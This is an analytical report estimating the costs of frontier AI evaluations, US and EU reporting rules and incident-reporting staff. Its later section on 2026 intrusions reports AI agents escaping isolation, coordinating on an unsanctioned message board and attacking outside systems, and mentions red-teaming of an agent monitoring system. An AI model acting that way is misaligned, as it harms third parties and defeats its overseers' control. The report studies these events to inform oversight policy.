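One pass through the nine leaderboard benchmarks ($4,400), RE-Bench ($840), MLE-Bench ($5,500) and PaperBench ($9,500) costs about $20,000. Running them all eight times on each of five versions of the model costs $0.8 million. If the evaluators give the model ten times the usual computing in each attempt, this rises to as much as $8.1 million. Employing a team of 50 for a year, with The Future Society's mix of salaries, adds $15.7 million. The programme then costs about $24 million, of which two-thirds is pay.

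The computing cost is consistent with a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. The speaker expected thorough and timely evaluation of new abilities to cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. If evaluators used 100 times the usual amount of computing instead of ten times, the programme would cost about $97 million.

Evaluation costs can be compared with the finances of a whole company, such as Anthropic. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts its spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that its revenue that quarter was $17 billion, which is an annual rate of $68 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*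 puts the initial cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre, with hardware at purchase price, at $38 billion.

| Denominator | Amount | $24 million programme | $97 million programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run, amortised, on the trend | $1 billion | 2.4% | 9.7% |
| A one-gigawatt data centre at purchase price | $38 billion | 0.06% | 0.26% |
| Anthropic's yearly computing bill | $40 billion | 0.06% | 0.24% |
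| Anthropic's yearly revenue | $68 billion | 0.04% | 0.14% |

The programme is invented, and Anthropic may spend much more or less. The table still shows that evaluation spending can equal a noticeable share of the cost of one training run but only a tiny share of the company's revenue. A company of Anthropic's size could easily pay for even the larger programme.

Yearly rates based on one quarter can mislead when a company grows this fast. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. If that half-year spending is doubled to give a yearly rate, the $24 million programme would be 0.13% of it, twice the share calculated from the third quarter.

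The $40 billion computing bill also includes the cost of answering customers' requests. Research computing would be a better denominator, because it covers training and experiments. Epoch AI has estimated how Anthropic divides its spending, but had to rely on press reports of the company's projections for 2025. The $24 million programme would equal 0.12% of research computing if research made up half of the bill, and 0.6% if it made up a tenth.

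### Why the ratio changes over time

Roodman and Bye found that the lowest price at which AI models could reach a given score fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year, across five benchmarks. The price falls fastest just after a score is first reached, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. On the science test, o3 reached 75% at 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 0.04 cents a question.

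*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower fall, of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. It also cites earlier results ranging from 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score. These studies use different benchmarks and periods, so the exact rate is uncertain, but all show a steep decline.

Safety evaluations benefit less from the falling price of a given level of performance than the figures suggest. A developer has to test its newest and most capable model, whose price reflects its new level of performance, and *The Price of Progress* notes that much of the recent progress on benchmarks came from using more expensive models. The falling price mainly helps people who want to check whether a cheaper model has caught up with last year's best one.

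The decline also applies only to the cost of running the model. About half of the $5,500 for MLE-Bench pays for rented chips on which the agent trains its own small models. If the price of tokens fell 13-fold and the rent stayed the same, the total would fall only to about $2,900. Expert pay and the cost of human trials wouldn't fall. In the $24 million programme, a 13-fold drop in the whole computing bill would cut the total by $7.5 million, to $16.3 million.

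The tests are also getting longer. Researchers at a machine-learning conference told The Information that models can now work on a task for hours or days, so an evaluation can take just as long. OpenAI's Noam Brown expected models to work "for weeks or indefinitely" before long. A task that needs 13 times as many tokens as last year's cancels out a year of falling token prices. A longer evaluation can also delay a model's release, however cheap the tokens are.

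Models can also detect when they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in real use. Evaluators therefore have to build more realistic settings, often by hand, and check whether the model still detects the test. They can check by running the same task in an obviously artificial version and a realistic one, which doubles the number of runs.

Testing new versions adds to the cost. The EU's Code of Practice requires repeat tests, and developers also test unfinished versions during training. Pythia, a family of 16 small research models, is an extreme case, with 154 saved versions of each model. Hugging Face cites a finding that testing so many versions could cost more than the original training. Frontier developers test far fewer versions, and their training costs are much higher.

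These costs will shrink as a share of a training run unless they keep up with training costs, which have been growing 2.4-fold a year. Anthropic's computing bill has grown even faster, from $433 million in 2023 to an annualized rate of almost $40 billion in late 2026. The Future Society's figure of $1.11 million would have been 0.26% of the 2023 bill. To keep the same share in 2026, Anthropic would have to spend about $100 million a year.

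## Estimates in working hours for United States reporting rules

US government agencies measure the work a reporting rule requires in burden hours, the working hours needed to supply the information. For frontier AI developers, published estimates range from 280 hours per company for a federal rule that never took effect to 2,810 hours for the first year of New York's RAISE Act. Even the highest estimate equals the work of less than one and a half full-time employees. Almost all of the hours are for paperwork rather than testing.

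### The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995, a federal agency needs approval from the White House's budget office before it can require companies to answer a set of questions. As part of this process, the agency estimates how long the answers will take:

**Burden hours per year = respondents × responses per year × hours per response**

In the terms of the basic calculation, this is N × F × H, with no wage, no purchases and no business-as-usual factor.

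In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed reporting rules for developers of the most advanced models. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) covered anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquired a very large computing cluster. California and New York later used the same training threshold. Each quarter, a company would email BIS a list of its covered activities, including those planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions about the company's training plans, the security of its model weights and the results of its red-team tests. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to supply anything missing and seven days to reply to further questions.

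BIS estimated that the reporting would take 5,000 hours a year "across all new respondents" and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It didn't divide the hours by task or convert them to dollars. It planned to use an approval it already held for surveys of defence-related industries, and thought the extra hours didn't require changing that approval's cost estimates.

The hours per company depend on how many companies share the total. The table assumes that a full-time employee works 2,000 hours a year.

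| Companies | Hours per company per year | Hours per quarter | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 333 | 83 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 500 | 125 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 250 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 1,250 | 2.5 |

Most commentators use 333 hours per company, which is right only if BIS assumed 15 companies. The total must rise with the number of companies, because each has to write its own reports. If BIS started from 500 hours each for ten companies, for example, the total for 15 should be 7,500. An analyst is also more likely to start from 500 or 1,000 hours than from 333, which is weak evidence that BIS assumed fewer than 15 companies or guessed the total.

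The word "new" adds to the uncertainty. BIS had sent some developers a mandatory survey in January 2024, and those that had answered it fully would only have to report changes. If the 5,000 hours exclude these companies, fewer than 15 share the total and the average per company is higher. BIS could also have asked companies how long the survey took them, but the proposal cites no such evidence.

### Objections from industry

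Trade associations told BIS that the estimate was too low. According to CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), an average of 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work, especially with quarterly reports. CCIA, which represents technology companies, asked for reports once or twice a year and 60 days to answer questions. It also asked that companies with nothing new to report be allowed to say so without repeating the details. The proposal already allowed a simple notification in that case, although CCIA found the wording unclear for models and clusters that stay in operation.

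The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, had surveyed its members and reached the same conclusion. It called 333 hours the "maximum" that BIS expected per company, but that figure is the lowest average, because it comes from dividing the total hours by the largest possible number of companies. SIIA (2024), a trade association for the software industry, also objected to quarterly reports.

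Neither CCIA nor the Chamber offered its own number of hours, though their members were best placed to produce one. Those members would also have borne the cost, which gave both groups a reason to call the estimate low. The Chamber's most useful evidence is its list of who would have to contribute: the teams that run computing infrastructure, build models, evaluate them and forecast customers' demand, and the lawyers who support them. If five teams shared 83 hours a quarter, each would have about two working days. That seems short for a first report on a new model and its security, but generous for a quarter in which little changed.

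Less frequent reports would save less time than the associations' emphasis on them suggests. If a first report takes 200 hours and each of three updates takes 44, the first year's total is 332 hours. Requiring only a single annual report would cut the number of reports by three-quarters but save 132 hours, or about 40% of the work.

PYMNTS's *Proposed Commerce Dept AI Rule Could Hike Costs for Small Businesses* quotes the only dollar estimate, $570,000 to $815,500 a year in staff costs. It came from Peko Wan, who co-runs Pundi X, a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency and is outside the industry that the rule covered. At $150 an hour, that would pay for 3,800 to 5,400 hours, at least 11 times the figure of 333. Wan was discussing start-ups and small businesses, but BIS expected the rule to apply only to "well-resourced technology companies". The article doesn't show how she reached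 her estimate, so it is weak evidence about the rule.

The Commerce Department never put the rule into force. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025, and AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) lists it only as a proposal. No company filed a quarterly report under it, so nobody can check the 5,000-hour estimate against experience.

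### California's estimate for ordinary businesses

In August 2024, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) made a much more detailed estimate of the cost of a different kind of rule, new privacy requirements for companies that handle consumers' personal information. The rules cover 52,326 businesses, such as retailers and professional firms, and apply to companies that use automated systems for decisions about people, like hiring or lending. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the RAISE Act, by contrast, exempts companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models. The California estimate is therefore not a guide to what a frontier developer will pay, but people often cite it in debates about AI laws, and its method is easy to follow.

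One of the rules requires a risk assessment before a company uses personal information in ways that could seriously affect people's privacy. The agency's economists asked industry sources how long the extra work would take and arrived at 120 hours. For the wage, they averaged the pay of office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61):

**120 hours × $56.40 = $6,768 per business**

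The agency's estimate of 120 hours counts only the work of organising and recording information for a risk assessment, because existing laws already required companies to gather most of that information. A complete assessment typically takes several employees months, according to the agency. The estimate assumes that every company already obeyed the existing laws, so it is probably too low for those that didn't.

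For the rules on automated decisions, the economists had less information. They judged that a business would need about three months, and assumed four to six hours of work on each of 60 working days. The total is 240 to 360 hours, which would cost $21,874 to $32,810 at a software developer's wage of $91.14 an hour. Much of the work consists of writing notices and answering requests, so a developer's wage may be wrong for part of it.

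The agency didn't know how many of the 52,326 businesses would have to comply with either rule. It calculated totals for 25%, 50% and 100% of them and used the average, which gave $207 million for risk assessments and $835 million for automated decisions in the first year. It expected costs in later years to be 15% to 30% of the first year's. With cybersecurity audits and some smaller changes, the first-year total came to $3.5 billion.

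The estimate for cybersecurity audits is more useful for large developers because it varies with a company's size:

| Annual revenue | Hours | Hourly rate | Cost of one audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $100 million | 750 | $75 (own staff) | $56,250 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 1,000 | $150 (small outside firm) | $150,000 |
| Above $1 billion | 1,250 | $290 (leading outside firm) | $362,500 |

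The hours are two-thirds higher for the largest companies than for the smallest, and the hourly rate is almost four times as high. An estimate that gives only hours can therefore leave out most of the difference in cost between them.

These totals are also for an early draft of the rules. National Law Review's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) reports that the agency cut back the rules on automated decisions in May 2025 and removed the regulation of AI. The final rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2025).

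In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Will Rinehart (2025), an analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, criticised California's choice of wages, arguing that many small businesses would have to hire outside specialists. At the market rate he used for a cybersecurity consultant, $148 an hour, the 120 hours for a risk assessment cost $17,760 instead of $6,768. He also objected to averaging the three scenarios, preferring to assume that every business would have to comply.

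Rinehart's objection to the wages is reasonable, but his ten-year totals seem to be ten times too high. Using California's figures, he puts the cost of risk assessments over ten years at $4 billion to $7 billion. The agency estimated $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each later year, which adds up to no more than $765 million before discounting. He gives $18 billion to $28 billion for automated decisions alone, although the agency expected the entire package to cost an average of $1.0 billion a year, or about $10 billion over the decade. The hours and first-year costs in his article don't have this problem.

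### Chatbots as compliance officers

Rinehart also tried a new way of estimating burden hours. In March 2025, he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to play compliance officers at companies subject to the Commerce and California rules and estimate how many hours compliance would take.

| Hours per company | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce rule, first year | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |
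| Risk assessments, first year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| Risk assessments, later years | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 |
| Automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |

Rinehart concluded that the chatbots "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" than the government, but this is true only of the later years. For the first year, ChatGPT's estimate for the Commerce rule is below the official one, and Grok's is 14% above it. Three months later, he wrote, more accurately, that the chatbots' figures were often similar to the official ones at first but higher in later years.

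The large gap on risk assessments may exist because the estimates cover different work. California's 120 hours exclude all work that earlier laws already required. A chatbot that estimated the time for a complete assessment would give a much higher number, even if its estimate of the extra work matched the agency's.

In June 2025, Rinehart used a similar method for the RAISE Act, which the New York legislature was still debating. The chatbots' estimates for a frontier developer ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) described the first-year work as "effectively requiring a full-time employee".

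One of Claude's answers, published as *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, divides the work into eight parts. The largest are writing the safety protocol (400 to 600 hours in the first year), legal and compliance work such as revising contracts (400 to 500 hours), and dealing with an independent auditor (300 to 400 hours). A breakdown like this lets readers challenge individual items, which they can't do with the Commerce Department's estimate of 5,000 hours.

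Claude added up its estimates incorrectly. It gave totals of 2,100 to 2,800 hours for the first year and 1,200 to 1,600 for each later year, but its eight items add up to only 1,900 to 2,600 and 800 to 1,115. The highest later-year figure in Rinehart's range, 1,600 hours, matches Claude's incorrect total. The correct sum would lower Claude's highest later-year figure by 30%.

### How far to trust the method

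The chatbots' highest estimate for the Commerce rule is four times their lowest, and for later years of the RAISE Act it is almost six times. Three models are too few to show how much of this variation comes from real uncertainty about the work and how much from the models themselves. Asking each model the same question many times, with small changes in wording, would help separate the two.

Chatbots could agree on an estimate and still be wrong, because they are trained on much of the same text, including official estimates and law firms' articles, and could share the same mistakes. The Commerce proposal contains the figure of 5,000 hours, and a chatbot trained on it might have used that figure as a starting point.

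Rinehart drew on research in which language models simulated 1,052 real people. The researchers interviewed those people at length, then checked how well the models reproduced their answers. Rinehart could not make this check because his simulated compliance officers had no real counterparts. He could have tested the chatbots on older reporting rules for which companies had recorded their hours. Without such a test, the results are plausible-sounding estimates of unknown accuracy. Rinehart himself calls them "heroic" and a "gut check".

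The official estimates aren't necessarily reliable either. According to Rinehart, agencies often rely on their analysts' personal judgement, and a 2018 government review found large overestimates and underestimates. A chatbot's itemised guess may be no worse than an official's unexplained one, but it can't show that the official was wrong.

Another weakness of the RAISE Act estimate is that the legislature and governor changed the bill after the experiment. The text Claude analysed required an independent audit every year, but the final law doesn't. Without the audit, Claude's items add up to 1,600 to 2,200 hours in the first year and 600 to 835 hours in each later year. The final law also has duties missing from Claude's list, such as a transparency report for each new model, regular summaries of risks from internal use, and the ownership disclosure statement. These could offset much of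 the reduction in hours, especially for a company that releases many models.

### The RAISE hours in staff and dollars

California's rates for cybersecurity audits can be used to convert the RAISE hours into dollars. A developer with revenue of $500 million, where the fuller duties begin, would pay $150 an hour, and the largest developers would pay $290. Both rates are what outside firms charge, so they should be high enough to cover the overheads of most in-house staff, although senior AI researchers can cost more.

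| RAISE Act estimate | Hours | Full-time staff | At $150 an hour | At $290 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, lowest | 1,070 | 0.5 | $161,000 | $310,000 |
| First year, highest | 2,810 | 1.4 | $422,000 | $815,000 |
| Later years, lowest | 280 | 0.1 | $42,000 | $81,000 |
| Later years, highest | 1,600 | 0.8 | $240,000 | $464,000 |

For a company with revenue of $500 million, the first year's paperwork would cost 0.03% to 0.08% of revenue at $150 an hour, and no more than 0.16% at $290. To cost 1% of revenue at the lower rate, the work would have to take about 33,000 hours, which is a year's work for 17 full-time employees and 12 times the highest estimate. Even if the chatbots' estimates were several times too low, the paperwork would still be a small expense for any company above the threshold.

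That conclusion covers only paperwork, because Claude's list includes time for recording test procedures and results but not for running the tests. A team of 50 evaluators, the size assumed in the hypothetical testing programme for a 2026 model, would work 100,000 hours a year, about 36 times the highest RAISE estimate.

The estimates in hours also leave out purchases, such as the auditor's fee. In the bill that Claude analysed, the 300 to 400 hours for audits cover only the developer's own time spent choosing, briefing and answering the auditor. California's estimate for a cybersecurity audit of a company with more than $1 billion in revenue suggests that the fee could be around $360,000, more than the developer's own time would cost even at $290 an hour.

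### Claims by sponsors and costs to the states

The RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York State Assembly, Alex Bores, has argued that compliance requires little new work. In the Tech Brew interview *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety*, he called the bill "light-touch" because it let developers design their own safety plans and then required them to follow those plans. He had sent several drafts to the major developers, starting in August 2024, and revised the bill after their comments. Rinehart quotes him as saying that most AI companies would not have to change much.

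Bores didn't give Tech Brew an estimate of hours or staff, and the developers don't seem to have published one for either state's law. He is in effect arguing that the business-as-usual factor is high. If developers already did 90% of the work, the highest first-year estimate of 2,810 hours would fall to 281 extra hours, or about $42,000 at $150 an hour. The companies that commented on his drafts could probably say whether 90% is realistic, but Bores's own account isn't good evidence because he sponsored the bill.

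Staffing figures for the government's side of the work are more specific. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that the state's Department of Justice expected SB 53 to cost it $1.1 million in the 2025–26 budget year and $2 million a year after that. The money would pay for outside consultants and eight staff, including lawyers, analysts and IT specialists, to review incident reports, investigate companies and enforce the law. The committee also listed $2.5 million for planning a public computing cluster, a part of the bill unrelated to developers' safety duties.

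The estimates for companies look small next to the department's eight positions. The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, an interview with Bores, puts the number of companies that the New York bill would cover at about ten. At 280 to 1,600 hours each, ten companies would together need between 1.4 and 8 full-time employees in a typical later year. California's Department of Justice therefore expected to need at least as many people for a similar law as all the companies combined. The chatbots' estimates may be too low, but the two figures don't have to match, because investigations and lawsuits take far more time than reading reports.

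The department's estimate is based on the July 2025 text, which sent incident reports to the Attorney General and required independent audits from 2030. The final law gives oversight to the Office of Emergency Services instead, according to Jones Walker, so some of the work moved to an agency whose costs the committee hadn't estimated.

Taxpayers fund the enforcement of California's law, but in New York large developers pay for their own oversight. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) places the new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. If the office cost $2 million a year, matching California's estimate, ten large developers would pay $200,000 each, and five would pay $400,000 each. The highest estimate for a developer's own paperwork in later years is $240,000, at $150 an hour. The fee could therefore cost a developer as much as the paperwork, and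 neither Rinehart's hours nor Claude's breakdown includes it.

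## How many staff incident reporting needs

Incident reporting takes less than half of a full-time employee's time at a developer that relies on its existing security staff and has one minor incident a year. It takes about nine employees at a developer that staffs a dedicated desk day and night and has several serious incidents. Both figures assume hypothetical workloads, because no developer seems to have published its actual workload. In the cheaper case, most of the money goes to being ready to report, so the number of reports is a poor guide to the cost.

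### What developers must report, and how fast

The AI Act requires reports only "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets four deadlines that depend on the harm. The two states each set one general deadline and a shorter one for emergencies.

| Rule | Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
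| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
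| Both states | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |

The reporting periods also start at different times. In the EU, the period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. Under the California Legislature's law, it starts on the day the developer discovers the incident. In the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 72 hours start when the developer decides that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, so it can't gain time by putting off the decision.

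A "critical safety incident" in New York is one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

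California's definition has the same four parts. Both are much narrower than the EU's list, which includes serious harm to one person's health, so most reports will probably go to the EU. The number of reports is hard to predict, partly because the Code leaves the criteria for reporting unclear, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* points out.

### From an alert to a final report

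A developer that follows the Code first has to detect incidents. It must monitor its own systems and outside sources such as the media, and make it easy for users and other companies to report problems.

Someone has to decide whether each alert describes a real incident, how serious it is and which laws apply. Most alerts will go no further than this triage. For the rest, investigators reconstruct what happened. The EU eventually expects a root cause analysis, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed.

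Lawyers then check what the developer may disclose and how a regulator could read it. The Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* calls it an open question whether this will hold in practice. Until that is settled, lawyers are likely to spend more time on each report.

Filling in the form is the quick part of incident reporting. A New York report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the developer was using the model internally. The European Commission published a template in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The first EU report requires more detail than New York's, such as the chain of events and the developer's response, but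 the developer can report the root cause later.

The rules differ more on follow-up. New York lets a developer amend its report but doesn't require it to, whereas the EU Code requires updates every four weeks and a final report.

The early steps depend on preparation. According to act legal, the evidence is often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a developer learns of an incident, so the Commission wants tracking in place beforehand. Even a developer with no incidents all year has to pay for this tracking, written procedures and staff who know how to use them.

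### A staffed desk or an on-call rota

The most expensive way to be ready is to keep someone at a desk at all hours. A week has 168 hours, and after leave, sickness and training, one employee provides about 35 productive hours a week:

**168 ÷ 35 = 4.8**

One desk therefore needs 4.8 people. They would cost $1.44 million a year, at $150 an hour and 2,000 paid hours each. If each person provided only 30 productive hours a week, the desk would need 5.6 people.

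None of the three sets of rules requires a desk staffed around the clock. The shortest deadline is 24 hours from discovery, so if an engineer discovers an emergency at 6 p.m. on Saturday, the developer has until 6 p.m. on Sunday to alert the authorities. The developer needs someone with the authority to file who can answer the phone at the weekend, but that person can be at home. New York also requires large developers to name three contacts for official inquiries, and existing employees can fill that role.

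An on-call rota among existing security staff is much cheaper. Suppose that one of eight employees is always on call outside a 40-hour working week, for 128 hours a week, at a standby rate of $15 an hour. The illustrative cost per year is:

- $100,000 in standby pay;
- $24,000 for 20 hours of training and drills for each of the eight;
- $75,000 for a quarter of one employee's time, to keep the procedures and contact lists up to date.

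The total is $199,000, about a seventh of the desk's cost. A developer that already has security staff on call also saves the standby pay, so its incremental cost is $99,000.

A developer might still want a staffed desk, because a model that breaks into another company's systems can do more damage if nobody stops it until the morning. But the desk would then be there to speed up the response rather than the report, so charging all of it to the reporting duty would overstate the cost of that duty.

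### Adding the cost of incidents

The rest of the cost depends on what happens during the year:

**Cost per year = readiness + (incidents × hours per incident × hourly rate)**

The hours in the table below are illustrative. They are for one incident reported under the EU Code, which has the heaviest follow-up duties.

| Step | Minor incident | Major incident |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | 4 | 40 |
| Investigation | 60 | 1,000 |
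| Legal review | 10 | 150 |
| First report | 6 | 40 |
| Follow-up | 20 | 270 |
| **Total hours** | **100** | **1,500** |

The major incident takes about six months to resolve, so the developer writes six updates, which take 35 hours each, and a final report, which takes 60 hours. The minor incident needs a single update.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness | On-call rota: $199,000 | Staffed desk: $1,440,000 |
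| False alarms | 50 at 2 hours each: $15,000 | Desk staff handle them |
| Reported incidents | 1 minor: $15,000 | 6 major: $1,350,000 |
| **Total** | **$229,000** | **$2,790,000** |
| Full-time staff | 0.4 | 9.3 |

In the low case, readiness makes up 87% of the cost. A second minor incident would add only 7%, and a year with no incidents would still cost $214,000. In the high case, readiness and incidents each make up about half of the cost. The severity of the incidents matters more than their number, since one major incident takes as much work as 15 minor ones.

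Developers would bear much of the cost of incidents even without a law. A developer whose model had broken into someone else's network would investigate anyway, if only to prevent a repeat. If the law adds only the legal review, the first report and the follow-up, it accounts for 460 of the 1,500 hours per incident, or 31%. For six major incidents, the law would then add work for 1.4 full-time employees instead of 4.5.

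### Investigating the 2026 intrusions

Several AI models broke into real computer systems during tests in 2026, and the published accounts suggest how much work an investigation takes. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

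Neither METR's figures nor OpenAI's statements show how many hours the work took, but the number of agents allows a rough estimate. If an investigator spent 30 minutes on each agent's records, 1,200 agents would take 600 hours, or 15 weeks of full-time work for one person. Other AI models can read such records much faster, though people would still have to check their conclusions.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four intrusions by its Claude models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had to establish how the models reached real systems and why they carried on. It concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and it found no attempt at concealment.

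Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, as METR described in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026). At 40 hours a week each, that is 240 hours, which falls between the minor and the major incident in the table. This total excludes the time of the OpenAI employees who helped them. It gives only a sense of the staff time an incident might need, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses rather than investigating an incident.

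These cases also show why triage can take a lot of staff time. In California, an intrusion that injures nobody and causes no catastrophic harm is a critical safety incident only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls and this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Anthropic's finding that its models concealed nothing suggests its four cases fall outside the definition. The OpenAI case is harder to classify because the agents got around their isolation, but it isn't obvious that this was deception. In the EU, a serious cyberattack by a model can be reportable regardless of why the model carried it out.

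A developer may therefore have to study a model's reasoning before it knows whether it has to file a report in California. The developer then incurs much of the cost of an investigation even if it files no reports.

### The federal rule on cyber incidents

The closest American precedent with a detailed cost estimate is a rule that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed in April 2024 under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Companies in sectors such as energy and health care would have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, as in New York.

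CISA expected the rule to cover up to 316,244 organisations and to produce 210,525 reports over 11 years, according to Cybersecurity Dive. SecurityWeek reports a figure of about 25,000 a year from 2026. At that rate, an organisation would file one report about every 13 years on average.

The proposal in the Federal Register puts the cost to industry at $1.44 billion over the whole period. About two-thirds of this, $974 million, falls in the first two years, mainly because CISA assumed that 12.9 million organisations would spend time reading the rule, most of them only to find that it didn't apply to them. That comes to no more than $75 each. From the third year, the cost drops to between $66 million and $69 million a year:

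**$67 million ÷ 25,000 reports ≈ $2,700 per report**

At $150 an hour, this sum would pay for 18 hours of work. The report itself should take less time, since the sum also covers keeping records.

CISA acknowledged that the number of reports was hard to predict because no comparable programme existed. Its high estimate of the combined cost to industry and government is $4.1 billion after discounting, 1.7 times its main estimate.

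At public meetings in 2026, some participants also warned that reports describing companies' systems and unfixed weaknesses would be a security risk if CISA collected them all in one place. CISA signalled that it might ask for less detail, according to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026). The final rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November 2026 (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026), so nobody can yet compare the estimate with companies' actual costs.

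Little of this estimate transfers to frontier developers. The largest item, the time that millions of organisations spend reading the rule, almost disappears when a law covers about ten companies. The cost per report is also misleading, because it is small compared with the cost of keeping staff on call. If ten developers each filed one report a year at $2,700, they would spend $27,000 in total. On-call rotas at the same ten developers would cost about $2 million, or $1 million if they already paid for standby. CISA lists uncertainties about the number of reports, the time needed to read the rule, storage and enforcement, but not about on-call staffing. This suggests that it assumed companies already had security teams.

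The investigations differ as well. After an ordinary cyberattack, a company investigates how an outsider got in and what they took, and many security firms sell help with this. A developer whose own model caused the incident also has to explain the model's behaviour, which few people can do. The most transferable part of the estimate is its structure, which combines a large initial cost, a smaller annual cost and wide uncertainty about the number of reports.

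### Staff at the regulators

Governments also pay to be ready for incident reports. CISA expected to need $115.9 million a year to run the federal programme, about 1.7 times what industry would spend in a typical later year. It noted that much of this cost would stay the same however many organisations the rule covered, because the government has to build the system for receiving and analysing reports.

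California's figures show the same pattern on a smaller scale. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists two posts and $618,000 in the governor's proposed 2026–27 budget for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports. The budget also included $2.2 million for the eight posts at the Department of Justice, close to the department's earlier estimate. In March 2026 the committee's staff recommended leaving both requests open, so the final numbers may differ.

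In the low case, ten developers together would need about four employees for incident reporting. That is fewer than the state's ten posts, but those posts also cover enforcing the rest of the law.

Two people can't staff a desk at all hours, but the emergency office may not need a new desk. It already runs a warning centre day and night, according to the California State Senate's *Wildfire oversight background* (2023). The state could have that centre take urgent calls about AI, just as a developer could rely on its existing on-call security team.

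If New York's oversight office cost as much as California's ten posts, which cost about $2.8 million a year, its annual fee would be $280,000 for each of ten large developers. That is more than the total low-case cost of a developer's own reporting work. The office could also grow. Its parent department tripled the staff of its virtual currency team in about four years, according to Asrow (2026), *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*.

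There is less evidence for the EU, because the Commission's estimate of 53 full-time equivalents for its AI Office covers the new tasks in the Digital Omnibus, not incident reports from frontier developers.

California's first annual summary of incident reports is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It should give analysts their first official evidence on how often developers report incidents.

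### Whether several laws mean duplicate work

A developer may have to report the same incident to authorities in the EU, California and New York. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes New York's law as "another unique state standard" and cites its 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's 15 days. *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*, from the law firm Jenner & Block, similarly objected that the federal cyber rule expanded companies' duties without harmonising them with other federal reporting requirements.

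One process can arguably serve every regime. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two states use the same definition of catastrophic risk. A developer that can meet New York's deadline can also meet California's, and an investigation that answers the EU's longer list of questions will also produce most of what New York requires.

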